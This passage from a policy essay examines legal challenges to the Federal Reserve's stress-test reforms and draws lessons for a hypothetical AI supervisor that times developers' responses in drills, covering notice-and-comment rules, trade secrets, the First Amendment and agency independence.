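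Some of the variation came from the scenarios. The ten-year Treasury yield stayed flat in the 2018 scenario and fell by about 2.2 points in the 2019 one, a difference that greatly changes the value of a bank's bonds. The models may also have contributed. A 2019 Bank Policy Institute study compared the Federal Reserve's projections with the banks' own for the same scenarios. The capital requirements implied by the Federal Reserve's projections changed about twice as much from year to year as those implied by the banks', and the correlation between the two sets of changes was only 25 percent.

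The low correlation is awkward for the Federal Reserve because two good measures of the same risk should move together more closely. But it does not show which measure was flawed. Banks' projections can be smooth because banks adjust their models when a scenario gets harsher, as European banks seem to have done in 2016. Some volatility is also desirable, since a test that gave the same result every year would be useless.

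Averaging reduces volatility whatever its cause. The table shows two cases for a bank whose yearly result would normally require a buffer of 4 percent. In one, a model error raises the result to 6 percent for a single year. In the other, the bank becomes riskier, and the result rises to 6 percent and stays there.

| Year | Error: yearly result (%) | Error: two-year average (%) | Riskier bank: yearly result (%) | Riskier bank: two-year average (%) |
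|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Averaging halves the effect of the error but makes it last twice as long. For the riskier bank, averaging delays half of the increase by a year. If that bank has $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, it holds $2 billion less capital in year 2 than it would need based on its latest result.

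A two-year average changes each year by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier. If results move up and down at random, that difference is typically as large as the difference between consecutive years, so averaging halves the typical change. The Federal Reserve expects its reforms to reduce volatility by about 50 percent, according to 鲍, and averaging alone might account for nearly all of that. If so, the Federal Reserve could have answered much of the complaint about volatility while keeping its models secret.

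### The cost to lending, and who corrects the errors

The associations argued that unpredictable requirements lead banks to hold extra capital that they "may not lend into the real economy". But banks do lend their capital, which is not a reserve of cash. A higher requirement does raise banks' funding costs, because shareholders usually expect a higher return than depositors, so some loans are no longer worth making.

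The US Chamber of Commerce claimed in 2018 that the tests might be causing steep declines in lending to small businesses. In a study published in 2020, Kristle Cortés and four other economists found that banks cut such lending, mostly to risky borrowers, after stress tests raised their implied capital requirements. But smaller banks took over the business, and total lending to small firms did not fall. After the 2026 test, 鲍 reports, large banks returned a record amount to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases, so a shortage of capital evidently did not limit their lending that year.

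The banks' argument about accuracy is stronger. Operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, cyberattacks and lawsuits, made up 22 percent of all projected losses in 2024. The Federal Reserve published only the operational risk total for all banks and did not tell each bank its own figure, so a bank could not correct errors in its estimate.

Since 2020 banks have been able to ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider a result. The associations complained that these requests rarely succeed, and asked how anyone could appeal without knowing the standard. After appeals, the Federal Reserve cut Goldman Sachs's buffer from 6.4 to 6.2 percent in 2024 and Morgan Stanley's from 5.1 to 4.3 percent in 2025. Appeals can therefore correct some errors even when the Federal Reserve's model is unpublished, but only errors that a bank can detect without seeing the model and wants to correct.

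The associations cited capital rules that US regulators had separately proposed in 2023 as proof that public comment improves rules. Of 356 comments, more than 97 percent opposed the proposal or raised substantial concerns. The critics included civil rights groups, manufacturers and academics as well as banks. The Federal Reserve's leaders then promised broad changes, and in September 2024 Barr outlined a version that roughly halved the proposed increase in capital requirements for the largest banks.

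Barr could cite the same episode to support his warning about a "one-way ratchet", since the comments came overwhelmingly from people who wanted lower requirements, and regulators lowered them. Neither the number of comments nor the regulators' retreat shows whether the original proposal was too strict.

The consumer advocacy group Better Markets sued on 10 September, accusing the Federal Reserve of bias in the banks' favour (Campbell 2026, *Lawsuit accuses Bowman, Fed of 'rigging' comment process*). The suit alleges that Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, coached bankers in "secret meetings" on how to comment on proposed capital rules. The allegation is unproven and does not concern the stress test, but it shows how much influence the consultation process can have if officials privately help one side to use it.

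### A rule or a search for weaknesses

Bowman defends the reforms as a way to keep the test strong. She argues that openness and more detailed models will assure the public that a bank's capital requirement properly reflects its risks. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that Bowman highlighted two provisions of the final rules on 18 September that came from public comments. The Federal Reserve does not expect the reforms to change overall capital requirements materially.

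Barr cast the only vote against the reforms. He expects them to significantly weaken both the test and the banks' ability to withstand a crisis. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official who now directs banking policy at Better Markets, thinks the test is an increasingly hollow way to set capital requirements. He would use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions.

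Bowman and Barr disagree partly about whether the test is meant to set a legal requirement or to find weaknesses that banks have missed or hidden. Banks have a good claim to see a formula that sets a legal requirement, but a predictable test will find fewer weaknesses. The Federal Reserve began using one test for both purposes with the 2020 buffer, and the lawsuit forced it to choose between them.

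Barr's plan to separate the test from capital requirements would also help supervisors defend the test in court. If the test had no automatic consequences, supervisors could change it every year, and a bank would find it much harder to argue that the model had the force of law. But the plan also needs higher fixed requirements to replace the buffer, and those would have to go through notice and comment. A board that outvoted him by six to one is unlikely to propose them. Without them, separation would greatly reduce capital requirements at banks such as Deutsche Bank's main US company, whose buffer is 11.5 percent.

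Tarullo warned in 2024 that the tests had become routine. Unemployment has peaked at 10 percent in each recent scenario, and all 32 banks passed in 2026. These passes could mean that banks now hold enough capital, which was the purpose of the tests. But the public learns little from a test that everyone expects every bank to pass, and yearly consultation will make surprises even rarer.

The reforms may not end the litigation. An agency that invites comments has to answer the significant ones, and a court can strike down a rule if the answers are poor. Each annual consultation gives banks another set of answers to challenge. The associations would probably start with their objection to "inordinate discretion."

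### What an AI developer could contest

Suppose developer C goes to court over its first result, which was 96 hours against a limit of 48.

C would probably begin with a procedural challenge. The 48-hour limit applies to every developer and a failure triggers a penalty, so a court would very likely treat it as a binding rule. If the supervisor adopted it without notice and comment, C should win. The supervisor also assumed that every developer would need 10 hours to choose and prepare a fix. That assumption works much like the environmental agency's groundwater model, and C could challenge it in the same way.

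C would find it much harder to challenge the 62 hours it needed to update every copy, because the supervisor measured them. Courts routinely accept an inspector's findings about one company without asking the agency to consult the public. Bank supervisors have to rely on models because they cannot stage a recession. An AI supervisor can stage a drill, so it should use measured times wherever possible and consult the public on the few general assumptions that remain. Even if C persuaded the court to replace the 10 hours with its own figure of four, its total would be 90 hours, and courts usually disregard an error that would not have changed the outcome.

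C might also object that the supervisor kept the date of the drill and the method of attack secret. The associations argued that an agency may not enforce secret law, but a supervisor can keep the details of a drill secret if the rules are public, just as a driving examiner can choose the route on the day. In 1999, however, the US Chamber of Commerce persuaded an appeals court to strike down a workplace inspection programme that the regulator had adopted without notice and comment. The programme let employers avoid most inspections by adopting safety measures that the law did not require. The court objected to this pressure, not to inspections themselves. An AI supervisor that offered lighter testing to developers with extra safeguards would run a similar risk.

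Congress could prevent many of these disputes by passing a law that lets the supervisor change test questions and methods without consultation. The Constitution would still require fair warning, so the standard itself would have to stay public and reasonably clear.

Trade secrets would matter more for AI developers than they did for banks. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled on pesticide data that the chemical company Monsanto had filed with the government. It held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it publishes them after promising confidentiality. The government owed nothing for data Monsanto had filed knowing the law allowed disclosure. An AI law should therefore specify, before developers file anything, what the supervisor will publish. The number of hours C took in a drill is hardly a trade secret, but the way its monitors detect misuse could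 be one.

Developers could also claim that disclosure rules violate the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. In 2024 an appeals court found that the social media company X was likely to win such a claim against a California law requiring platforms to report how they moderate hate speech and other controversial content. Its sister company xAI made a similar claim in December 2025 against a California law on disclosing training data. A requirement that developers publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk could face the same objection. A supervisory test has a legal advantage over mandatory self-assessment because the supervisor publishes its own findings and does not make the developer say anything.

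The First Amendment could be a greater obstacle to the remedies. A developer that wants to let anyone download its model might argue that the weights are speech and that an order to withhold them is censorship. In the 1990s academics made this argument about encryption software, and some courts agreed that computer code can be protected speech. Whether model weights count is unsettled. An order to C about how it serves business customers would be easier to defend as ordinary product regulation.

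### An agency with less protection than the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve began to give way before the banks had filed their complaint, even though it was unusually well placed to resist them. It pays its costs from its own income, its governors serve terms of up to 14 years, and the president cannot remove them over a policy disagreement.

An AI supervisor in an ordinary department would have none of this protection. The president could replace its head or tell its lawyers to settle a case on the developers' terms. Congress could cut its budget after a lobbying campaign, a threat OFHEO faced when it supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Funding the supervisor through a levy on developers would help. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a funding arrangement that spares the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from asking Congress for money every year. But the following year Congress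 nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw, so such an arrangement protects an agency only until Congress changes it.

Delay would also hurt an AI supervisor more than a bank supervisor. The banks' suit, the pause and the new rules took almost two years, during which the old buffers stayed in force. If a court suspended an AI test for that long, developers could release and replace several generations of models without it. The law could keep a restriction in place while a developer appeals and require courts to decide urgent cases within weeks. The supervisor would also need enough lawyers and economists to answer comments, so that its few AI specialists don't spend their time doing so.

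The associations never disputed the Federal Reserve's right to test banks, because Congress had ordered annual tests in the Dodd-Frank Act. The White House accord gives no agency a comparable power over AI developers, and since *Loper Bright* courts have been less willing to find such a power in a vague statute. A developer would first challenge the supervisor's authority to demand access to an unreleased model, publish the test result or restrict the model's use. Unless Congress explicitly grants each of those powers, the supervisor could lose before a court considers whether its test was fair.
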